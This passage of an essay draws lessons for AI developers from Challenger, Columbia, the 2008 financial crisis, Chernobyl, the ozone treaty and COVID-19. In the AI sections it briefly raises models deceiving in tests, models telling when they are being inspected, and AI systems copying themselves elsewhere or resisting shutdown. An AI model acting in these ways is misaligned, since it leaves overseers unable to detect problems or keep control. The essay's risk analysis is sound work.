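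Lund later tried to explain this to the Commission. Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim to be ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. He noticed the reversal only days afterwards. It more or less decided the matter, because the evidence was inconclusive and would have stopped a launch that required proof of safety. A and B in Karnofsky's story are also arguing over whether safety or danger has to be proved.

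Better evidence was available that night. The managers had looked only at the flights with damaged seals, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

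35 / 10,626 ≈ 1 in 300

This somewhat overstates the case, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But the simple comparison would have given Boisjoly the number he lacked. At launch, Challenger's joint was at about 31°F (−1°C), 22°F colder than on any previous flight.

The managers who heard the warning overruled it and did not tell their superiors, so the NASA officials with the final say never heard about the dispute. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known. The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

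### Foam strikes before Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, and it did not fail again. But NASA was already accepting another fault in the same way. The shuttle's large external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam to prevent ice, and pieces of foam broke off during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that the design rules forbade this, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. In 1986 the shuttle programme's manager told the Rogers Commission that foam damage was an example of how well NASA managed risk.

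As flights kept landing safely, NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. It gradually labelled foam strikes "in-family", its term for a problem it had seen and analysed before. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, exposing the metal skin to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander told the board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

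In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long came off the tank near where it attached to the shuttle, and dented a booster. NASA had classed every earlier loss it had noticed from that spot as an anomaly, which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and then let its deadline slip until after the next two missions. The reasoning on a briefing slide was that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of the foam staying on at 99%. The Columbia accident board later counted seven losses from that spot in the 72 flights with pictures good enough to check, or about one flight in ten. NASA had missed two of them until the board asked it to look again.

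Columbia, the second of those two missions, launched on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same spot hit its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Film of the launch showed the strike but not the damage. According to a NASA case study (2013), contractor engineers classified the strike as "out-of-family", which made it more worrying than earlier ones, and a manager, Wayne Hale, agreed to request images from secret military equipment. The board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage.

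None of the requests succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the approach to the military after finding nobody who would say the images were required. This put the engineers in the position Boisjoly had been in, since they needed images of the wing to show that the images were required. According to the journalist Tim Furniss, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also kept it from accepting an outside agency's offer to take images. Gehman said nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, although the board's final report describes a rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home.

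While Columbia was in orbit, Ham wrote in an email about NASA's reasons for flying after the October foam strike, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." But most of her questions about foam concerned the next mission, which would need its own justification for flying.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

To test how people learn from near misses, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary unmanned spacecraft project (*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, 2008). The manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. Everyone read about the same decisions, but there were three endings. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused trouble, and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the spacecraft was lost.

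The lucky manager and the manager whose spacecraft was lost had made identical decisions, and the same flaw had shown up in both flights. Yet participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both well above the unlucky one. NASA staff and students both made this mistake.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had people choose between a risky option and a safer one. Those who had learned of earlier near misses took the risk more often. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. Taking more risk could have been sensible if they had lowered their estimate, because surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less deadly than people thought.

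People made these choices on paper, where nobody could die, so we can't tell from them how large the effect is in a real launch decision. In a later paper with Matthew Cronin (2012), Dillon and Tinsley found that people became less careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA took the first view in its slide about 112 flights without dangerous damage, while the commander of Atlantis took the second.

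### Rule-followers or managers under pressure?

One of the two main explanations for why NASA launched Challenger comes from the Commission. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer.

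Vaughan went back to NASA's documents and the Commission's interviews, did her own interviews, and came to think that people had mostly followed the rules. Waivers, which look like rule-breaking to an outsider, were an official procedure. Thiokol's own engineers had repeatedly judged the damage acceptable. In NASA's engineering culture, arguments had to be backed by numbers, and on the night before the launch Boisjoly had only photographs and an informed opinion. Mulloy maintained afterwards that no launch rule had required him to tell his superiors. In her later comparison of the two accidents, Vaughan describes a gradual slide whose origins were "patterned and systemic".

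Her account explains the years before the launch better than the final night. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the usual burden of proof was reversed that night, so in this respect NASA's managers were departing from their own custom. Customer pressure is a natural explanation, although Mason denied that NASA's remarks affected him much.

The readings also overlap, because Vaughan thought pressure to keep flying had become so ordinary that people no longer noticed it as pressure, and Columbia Magazine lists "production pressures" among the causes of normalization. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had set February 19, 2004 as the launch date for a piece of the International Space Station and had used up all the slack in its schedule. The board thought this "may well have subtly influenced" how managers treated the foam. One worker told the board that such a schedule probably affects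 decisions even when people don't want it to.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of its report, uses Vaughan's term for both accidents. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it is not an independent test of her theory. The foam's history is better evidence because NASA recorded it before Columbia was lost.

Gradually relaxing safety rules does not always end in disaster. Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its rules on cracks in the main engines' turbine blades, until a crack no longer counted as a failure. Those engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and engineers seem to have fixed the cracking.

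### What carries over to AI developers

An AI company that has released many models without a catastrophe is in much the same position as NASA after 24 flights. Its record rules out a very high risk per release, but is little help in telling a small risk from a tiny one. Its record is also weaker evidence than NASA's, because each new model differs from the last and is often more capable.

AI developers could also fall into the habit of measuring each new problem against the last one they accepted. If a company tolerates some deception in one model's tests, its staff may judge the next model by whether it deceives more than the last. Developers also have to choose between stopping until they understand an alarm and continuing until someone proves the danger. At OpenAI in 2026, evaluation runs resumed after an alert. If Vaughan is right, hiring more conscientious managers will not be enough,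 and someone outside the team will have to keep comparing the results with the original standard.

But the shuttle's engineers had advantages that AI developers lack. Their design called for no erosion. They knew how a leak would destroy the vehicle, and argued only about how likely it was. They could recover a booster from the sea, take it apart and measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch. Nobody has a comparable design for what should happen inside a trained model, and experts still disagree about whether misalignment would lead to disaster at all. Unlike an O-ring, a model may also be able to tell when someone is inspecting it.

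This makes it easier to excuse an AI company for missing a danger and harder to detect when one is rationalizing away a warning. After Challenger, the president appointed a commission that obtained NASA's internal memos and questioned its managers. A private company that investigates its own AI chooses what to publish, unless a law or agreement requires disclosure.

Even that inquiry only partly succeeded. It got the joint fixed, but 17 years later NASA lost Columbia's crew after accepting a different fault in the same way. NASA could try again after Challenger only because the disaster left the agency and the rest of society intact.

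## The 2008 financial crisis: warnings against a profitable business

The most powerful financial regulators in the United States heard the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and disagreed with them, whereas the dispute over Challenger's seals never reached the officials who could have stopped the launch. Experts in official positions gave several of the financial warnings in public, years before the crisis.

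The crisis began with American home loans. In the early 2000s lenders made more and more subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit records. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages together and sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which are shares in the repayments. They also kept many of these securities and paid for them largely with borrowed money. After house prices peaked in 2006, borrowers began to default, and nobody knew which banks held the losses. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, several other giant firms nearly followed, and banks became afraid to lend to one another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, reported in January 2011 that about four million American families had lost their homes.

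### Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. It can protect a company against a rise in interest rates or let a speculator bet on one. By the 1990s large dealers were trading huge numbers of derivatives privately, "over the counter", where outsiders could not see who owed what to whom. Government auditors had already found that the sudden failure of one big dealer could endanger the others, according to *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. Congress held hearings, but the dealers lobbied hard against new rules, and Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank), also opposed them.

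Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversaw some of these markets. At a meeting in April 1998, other officials pressed her to drop her plans for derivatives, as the watchdog group POGO later documented in *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. She still published a "concept release" on May 7. It asked for comments to help the agency decide whether its approach to the market was still appropriate, and it proposed no rule (CFTC, 1998).

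Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, replied the same day with a *Joint Statement* (1998). They expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether Born's agency, the CFTC, had authority over these contracts. They had a serious argument. The law required some derivatives to trade on an exchange, so if the CFTC hinted that this law covered private contracts, people might doubt that existing ones were valid. Greenspan also thought that professionals who negotiated privately with each other did not need this kind of regulation.

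The three men asked Congress to temporarily bar the CFTC from acting. Born argued against this before a Senate committee in July. In September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, and neither regulators nor its main trading partners had known the size of its positions. The New York Fed arranged for a group of large dealers to rescue it. Greenspan told Congress that a default could have hurt firms with no direct connection to the fund.

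This warning shot clearly illustrated Born's concern, but Congress still passed the moratorium within weeks. In 2000, after Born had resigned, a new law removed most oversight of private derivatives, and by June 2008 the market had grown more than sevenfold.

Rubin testified years later that he had personally agreed with Born, but that the financial industry's opposition was insurmountable. Levitt told Stanford Magazine, in *Prophet and Loss*, that he wished regulators had done more. If Rubin remembers correctly, he believed the warning but thought he could not act on it. Greenspan did not believe it, but because both men had signed the statement, their positions looked identical from the outside.

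Born did not predict a housing crash, and credit default swaps, the derivatives that did the most harm, were a small part of the market in 1998. In a credit default swap, the seller promises to pay if a borrower fails to repay a debt. The insurance company AIG took on about half a trillion dollars of credit risk this way without having to set anything aside for losses. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a dissent from the Inquiry Commission's report, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas argue that other kinds of derivatives played no meaningful part in the crisis. Born's inquiry might have led to rules that exposed AIG's position, or to rules about something else.

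### Warnings about mortgages

A 1994 law gave the Fed power to restrict abusive home loans. Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, said he urged Greenspan in 2000 to use the Fed's powers against subprime lenders. "He was opposed to it, so I didn't really pursue it," Gramlich told the Wall Street Journal in 2007, in an interview quoted in ProPublica's *The Regulators Who Saw Crisis Coming*. Greenspan later said he did not recall the conversation. ProPublica notes that Gramlich's public statements in 2000 were mainly about the harm to homeowners, so a regulator could have accepted them all without seeing any danger to the banks.

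The Fed barely changed its rules. Some states passed stricter lending laws, but federal regulators exempted nationally chartered banks from many of them. In September 2004 Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the FBI, warned publicly that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. The FBI had moved many of its financial-crime agents to counterterrorism after September 11.

Staff inside the lenders gave warnings too. At New Century, which became the second-largest subprime lender, staff who checked the quality of loans found severe errors and signs of predatory lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the company ignored these problems and stripped power from two departments that had noticed them. New Century made most of its loans for immediate sale, so if a borrower defaulted two years later, someone else would usually bear the loss.

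For several years, low default rates seemed to support the lenders. While house prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't keep up the payments could sell the house or take out a bigger loan against it, so bad loans looked like good ones. Anyone waiting for defaults to confirm the warnings was therefore unlikely to see them until prices stopped rising.

### Rajan and the central bankers

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, criticized the financial system as a whole at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. That year's conference was a tribute to Greenspan. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, started from how investment managers are paid. They gain a lot when they beat their rivals and lose less when they fall behind, so they are tempted to take tail risks, bets that pay well most of the time but very occasionally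 cause a severe loss.

Suppose a manager guarantees a company's debt for $3 million a year. There is a 2% chance each year that the company will default, in which case the manager's investors have to pay $200 million. On average they lose money:

$3 million − (0.02 × $200 million) = −$1 million a year

But the chance of getting through ten years without a default is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

About four in five managers who did this would make steady profits for a decade. Their clients would think they were talented, and rivals who had refused to offer such guarantees would look worse.

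Rajan added that managers tend to copy one another, because a manager who loses money alongside everyone else can blame the market. Many of them may therefore hold the same hidden risk. He also doubted that banks could steady the system in a crisis as they had before, because when they sold risks on, they kept the most complicated part. He thought these changes might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown. As one remedy, he suggested making managers keep some of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

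Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", that private firms are generally quite effective at protecting themselves and that regulators can easily make things worse. He pointed out that Japan, which had kept the old bank-centred system, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial economy in the previous 15 years. He thought investment firms were in business for the long term and would not let employees endanger the firms' reputations.

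Kohn's main evidence was that the new system had held up between 2001 and 2003, when share prices fell sharply and defaults rose, but lenders kept lending and the recession was mild. Rajan had anticipated this argument in his speech, asking whether past shocks had been large enough and "in the right places", since a blow to credit markets could do more damage than a fall in shares. Kohn granted that people might overestimate the economy's stability, but he saw no case for the intervention in pay that Rajan wanted. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary who had opposed Born in 1998, called the premise of Rajan's speech "slightly Luddite", according to Business Standard's *India envy*.

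The Fed heard all three warnings. Greenspan had opposed Born, Gramlich said Greenspan had turned him down, and Rajan spoke at a conference in Greenspan's honour. The warnings concerned different parts of the same system: hidden debts between dealers, bad loans, and pay that rewarded concealed risk. Together they should have been more worrying than any one alone, but the Greenspan doctrine led to the same answer each time, so further warnings did not help. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress he was in "shocked disbelief" that self-interest had not led lenders to protect themselves.

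### How calm years made the danger look small

Banks had numbers to back up their confidence. Many used a method called Value at Risk, which JP Morgan first developed. A bank uses past price movements to estimate a loss that it expects to exceed on only, say, one day in 20. The estimate doesn't show how bad that one day could be, and it depends on which years the bank includes. If house prices never fell nationwide during those years, the model will treat a nationwide fall as close to impossible.

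The credit rating agencies, which grade how safe a bond is, made a related mistake. They assumed that if one mortgage-backed security failed, a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time. Take five securities from five parts of the country, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

If a nationwide fall in house prices would make every loan fail, the chance that they all default is 1 in 10. The two calculations use the same loans and differ only in their assumption about how the defaults are connected.

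This exposure to a national slump resulted partly from an earlier safety measure. Lawrence Lindsey, a former Fed governor, told the Inquiry Commission that regional housing slumps used to make local banks fail, so officials encouraged a national market in mortgages. That protected a bank in Texas from a slump in Texas, but it also meant that banks everywhere owned pieces of the same loans.

NASA's managers had also relied too much on a short run of successes, but their confidence did not make the O-rings any weaker. In a housing market, confidence can increase the risk, because people who believe that prices can't fall borrow more and bid prices higher, which makes the eventual fall larger. Low measured risk also made it easier for banks to justify holding less money against losses. The Inquiry Commission concluded that, too often, "risk management became risk justification".

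### Why a bank could not easily stop

A bank's capital is the part of its assets that it bought with its owners' money instead of borrowed money. When assets lose value, the bank still owes its lenders the full amount, so the loss comes out of capital first. By one measure, the five largest American investment banks had as little as $1 of capital for every $40 of assets in 2007. The table compares two invented banks, each with $100 of assets, and leaves out the interest they pay.

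| | Cautious bank | Highly indebted bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| Borrowed money | $90.00 | $97.50 |
| Return on capital if assets rise 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Capital left if assets fall 3% | $7.00 | −$0.50 |

After a 3% fall, the indebted bank owns $97 of assets and owes $97.50, so it is bankrupt, while the cautious bank has only had a bad year. In practice the indebted bank may fail even sooner, because lenders who foresee this can stop lending to it. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, which it had to persuade lenders to renew every day. A bank that rushes to sell assets for cash also pushes down the price of similar assets held by other banks.

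Caution was hard to keep up because, while prices are rising, the indebted bank earns four times as much on its owners' money (third row of the table), and the cautious bank's shareholders will want to know why. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He later told the Inquiry Commission that a bank could not stay out of a business for a year until it became more rational, because its bankers would leave, leaving nobody to do the business afterwards.

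Prince was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, not mortgages. Citigroup's worst losses came from mortgage securities, and he had not seen the danger in those. He told the Inquiry Commission that he would not have paid any attention to $40 billion in mortgage investments with top credit ratings. His remark shows how competition can keep a bank in a market that its chief executive distrusts, but it does not show that Citigroup knowingly took the risks that led to its mortgage losses.

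As lending standards fell, the large investment firm PIMCO chose not to buy certain mortgage-based investments. But one firm's withdrawal does little to make the system safer if others take its place, and cautious banks lost staff and investors to reckless ones. Formal models of an AI race describe a similar trap. Regulators could have eased this pressure on banks by requiring all of them to hold more capital. But the American regulators who could have imposed such a rule mostly trusted firms to police themselves, and firms could often choose their regulator, which encouraged regulators to be lenient.

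### Avoidable, or obvious only afterwards?

The Inquiry Commission split, with a majority of six concluding that the crisis was avoidable and that people in finance and government had "ignored or discounted" warning signs. Its prime example was the Fed's failure to set sensible standards for mortgages. The majority rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked the power to act. One of the six was Brooksley Born, so the majority's account of derivatives is not independent support for her view.

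Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas agreed that bankers had managed risk "appallingly" badly but thought the majority had blamed too much on American deregulation. They noted that Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, and that banks failed across Europe, including in countries with stricter rules than the United States. The three dissenters gave more weight to large inflows of cheap money from countries such as China and the oil exporters, which pushed investors into riskier loans in both the United States and Europe. They also repeated the conventional wisdom that a bubble is hard to spot while it is happening.

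Wallison's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement* (2011) blamed American housing policy. By his count, government pressure to widen home ownership had helped create 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, half of the country's mortgages. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has challenged his argument, which depends heavily on that number. The other dissenters' point about Europe is also a problem for his argument, although he replied that foreign housing bubbles caused only small mortgage losses when they burst.

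Wallison's most useful argument is about hindsight. He doubted that any of the hundreds of financial experts the Inquiry Commission interviewed had been confident enough of a crisis to bet real money on it. That goes too far, since the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry made fortunes by betting against mortgage securities. But they were a tiny minority, and in a large market somebody is always betting on a crash. Histories of 2008 also leave out the economists who warned of disasters that never came.

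The argument that the crisis was avoidable is stronger if it doesn't depend on foresight. Officials could have required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay, and could have found out what AIG owed, without predicting a global panic. Both steps would have been sensible even if the chance of a crisis had been small. The European failures suggest that stricter American mortgage rules would not have prevented every bank collapse. They are weaker evidence against Rajan's argument about pay, imitation and hidden risk, which applied to Frankfurt and London as much as to New York.

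### The rescue, and whether AI has one

The damage could have been much worse. In March 2008 the Fed helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. In September the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought or guaranteed a huge share of American mortgages. The Fed also lent AIG $85 billion that month. In October Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. The panic ended in early 2009, though the harm to jobs and incomes lasted for years.

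Hennessey and colleagues describe the choice officials faced over AIG. An unnecessary rescue would waste public money and infuriate voters, but wrongly letting the company fail might collapse the global financial system. Officials therefore acted without waiting for proof. The same reasoning would have supported Born's much more modest request for information ten years earlier.

The rescue was improvised and could have failed. The Inquiry Commission's majority found that officials had no comprehensive plan and did not understand how the big firms were connected. Lehman had no willing buyer, and Fed officials said they could not legally lend it enough. The House of Representatives voted down the first version of the $700 billion rescue bill. Wallison adds that rescuing Bear Stearns had led investors to expect the government to save every large firm, which made Lehman's failure a greater shock.

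The rescue worked because the banks lacked money in the panic, and a central bank can create as much money as it likes. Governments could take over bad debts and spread the cost over many years of taxes. The houses were still standing, and the people who ran the Treasury and the Fed were still in charge.

Some harms from AI could be repaired in a similar way. If AI agents emptied bank accounts or shut down a hospital's computers, engineers could restore backups and governments could compensate the victims. A loss of control over AI would be different, because governments have no reserve of control to supply afterwards in the way the Fed supplied dollars.

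The nearest equivalent would be the ability to shut down data centres quickly and keep essential services running without them. Governments would have to build and rehearse this in advance, and use it before an AI system had copied itself elsewhere or become able to resist. In 2008 officials had six months between the falls of Bear Stearns and Lehman, and were still unprepared. A shutdown plan could also encourage the kind of complacency Wallison saw after Bear Stearns, if companies and governments came to believe they could take risks now and switch the AI off later.

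## Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19: what governments did after a shock

Some people expect governments to ignore early signs of danger from AI but hope that a bad enough incident would make governments take the danger seriously. Their favourite precedent is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two binding treaties on nuclear accidents. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed to halve their use of the chemicals suspected of causing it. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but seven years after the first known cases, the main treaty it prompted is still not in force.

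### The warnings before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils as it flows past the fuel. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so in certain conditions more steam meant more power, which boiled more water. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. But each rod had a length of graphite below it, and when a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly speed up the reaction there.

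Engineers had already seen signs of these problems. A group of safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described three earlier events in its INSAG-7 report of 1992:

- In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant showed that a local surge in the reaction could damage an RBMK.
- In 1982, fuel failed in another reactor at Chernobyl, which pointed to further weaknesses in how the Soviet Union designed and ran these reactors.
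- In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the rods could briefly increase the power.

The organizations that ran the plants shared little information, so Chernobyl's operators did not know what had gone wrong at Leningrad or why. The chief design engineer for RBMK reactors did tell the other plants about the Ignalina fault and said he would correct the design, but he changed nothing, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. The chief engineering organization also announced that it would stop operators from pulling the rods all the way out, but it never did, and apparently everyone forgot about it. Many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

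They occurred during a test on the night of the accident. The operators had planned to run it at 700 megawatts of heat, could not get the power back up to that level, and went ahead at 200 megawatts with almost all the rods withdrawn. The IAEA group was not certain what started the surge that destroyed the reactor, but thought inserting the rods had probably been decisive.

Chernobyl's control rods got hardly any analysis, whereas NASA's engineers had reviewed the shuttle's damaged seals before one flight after another and found reasons to accept them. Chernobyl is therefore a better example of Turner's incubation period than of the normalization of deviance. People also knew how to fix the fault. After the accident, Soviet engineers installed better rods and cut the time needed to insert them from 18 seconds to 12. They had thought some of their improvements necessary before 1986.

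### Two treaties in five months

Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl on April 28, before the Soviet government had admitted there had been an accident. Radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Western governments were indignant about the delay and estimated their losses, mostly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

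The IAEA's governing board called for two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, by mid-August, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. The agency's members adopted them on September 26. One requires a country to give notice of a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours, and the other sets out how countries request and provide emergency help. The notification treaty took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

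The drafters could work this fast because much of the text already existed. Governments had discussed an emergency assistance treaty in the 1960s but given up. Their interest returned after an American nuclear accident in 1979, but they decided that a treaty would take too long and chose to write voluntary guidelines first (Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall, 2019, *Overview of the International Legal Framework Governing the Safe and Peaceful Uses*). The IAEA published these guidelines in 1984 and 1985, so they were available when Chernobyl opened what Kingdon calls a policy window.

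The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines on reporting accidents, yet it kept quiet about Chernobyl for nearly three days. When Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, was asked what the new treaty would have changed, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to understand how large the accident was and that contamination would cross the border. A government could offer the same excuse under the treaty, because it must report an accident only when radiation is likely to reach another country and matter for safety there. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference left this for later discussion. The treaty also leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five countries that then admitted to having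 such weapons promised to report those accidents voluntarily.

Neither treaty made any reactor safer. Governments did not agree on a Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. It commits members to general principles and requires them to criticize one another's safety reports every three years, but it has no penalties. Rautenbach and colleagues think these reviews have worked much better than pessimists expected, though all three worked for the legal office of the IAEA, which supports the reviews.

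Two other nuclear accidents led to much weaker international action. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though very little radiation escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the manufacturer and the American regulator had disregarded several earlier warnings, including one from 1977, when a valve stuck open at a similar plant. The United States tightened its rules, and its nuclear industry set up a body to inspect plants. Other governments studied the accident but mostly treated it as an American problem.

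The Convention on Nuclear Safety already existed when the Fukushima disaster struck Japan in 2011, and Japan had assured the other members in 2010 that it was complying. After the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making international safety standards and inspections compulsory. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that China, India and the United States refused. Switzerland then suggested safety targets for all reactors, including existing ones. The United States and other countries with old reactors objected that they might have to close plants that were too expensive to upgrade. According to the IAEA (2015), members could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a declaration instead, which Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* describes as a non-binding pledge.

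European countries had been requiring upgrades at their plants for years, so the Swiss proposal would have cost them less, and most of them supported it. In 1986 governments only had to promise to warn their neighbours and help organize aid. The chance of a treaty after an accident may depend less on how severe the accident was than on what powerful countries would have to give up.

### The ozone treaty came before the proof

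In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they reach it intact. Strong ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because it comes free again after each reaction.

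The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits for about a decade. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, and the harm was still theoretical. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market, patented a way to make the leading alternative in 1980. In 1986 a DuPont spokesman still saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*.

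In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was dropping sharply every spring. No model had predicted this, and the researchers had at first suspected their instruments. By chance, governments already had a forum for negotiating a response. Two months earlier, they had agreed on the Vienna Convention, which did not limit CFCs but gave the UN Environment Programme the power to start negotiating limits, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Formal talks began in December 1986, according to the National Security Archive (2024), and ended nine months later, on September 16, 1987, with the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in the main CFCs from their 1986 levels.

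Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the ozone hole had been proven, according to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no worldwide loss of ozone for at least 20 years, and the available measurements showed a decrease in the ultraviolet light reaching the ground. At about the time of the signing, an expedition to Antarctica found that chlorine was the main cause of the hole. Benedick dates the definitive proof to March 1988, after which governments moved quickly to strengthen the treaty.

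Long before anyone could explain the ozone hole, it may have helped build political support for a treaty. It was alarming and easy to picture, and it showed that the models could be badly wrong. It also helped that George Shultz, the American secretary of state, found the scientific case for a treaty convincing, even though the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation and some of its officials fought the treaty until late in the talks.

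The dates only partly support another common explanation, that manufacturers dropped their opposition once they had substitutes to sell. In March 1988, six months after countries signed the treaty, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Then a scientific panel reported ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after its refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. The company had known about one substitute for more than a decade but had little reason to invest in it while cheap CFCs remained legal everywhere, and the treaty helped create a market for substitutes.

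The negotiators also let governments tighten the Montreal Protocol as the science developed, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains, so governments did not have to agree in 1987 on how bad the problem was. They later turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries, because China and India would not join without one. The world has now phased out about 98% of the chemicals that damage ozone. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists advising the UN expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. If governments had waited for proof before building a forum for negotiations, recovery would have taken even longer.

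### COVID-19 and the lost month

Experts had predicted a pandemic for years, and in 2019 their warnings were unusually direct. That September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not prepared. Earlier that year the US health department had run Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu virus from China killing 586,000 Americans. The officials taking part struggled to work out which agency was in charge.

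Nobody could say when such a pandemic would come, and governments had heard similar warnings before. In 2009 the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out much milder than feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. A minister who put off pandemic planning for another year in 2018 would have faced no consequences that year.

On December 31, 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. It declared an international emergency on January 30. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events at the request of the WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have done so at least a week earlier. The panel was more critical of governments' response, and called February 2020 a "lost month". Most governments waited to see how the virus would spread, and took strong measures only when their hospitals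 began to fill up.

A month is a long time in an epidemic. If infections double every four days, which is a reasonable assumption for the early spread of COVID-19 without restrictions, then over the 29 days of that February they multiply by

2^(29/4) ≈ 150

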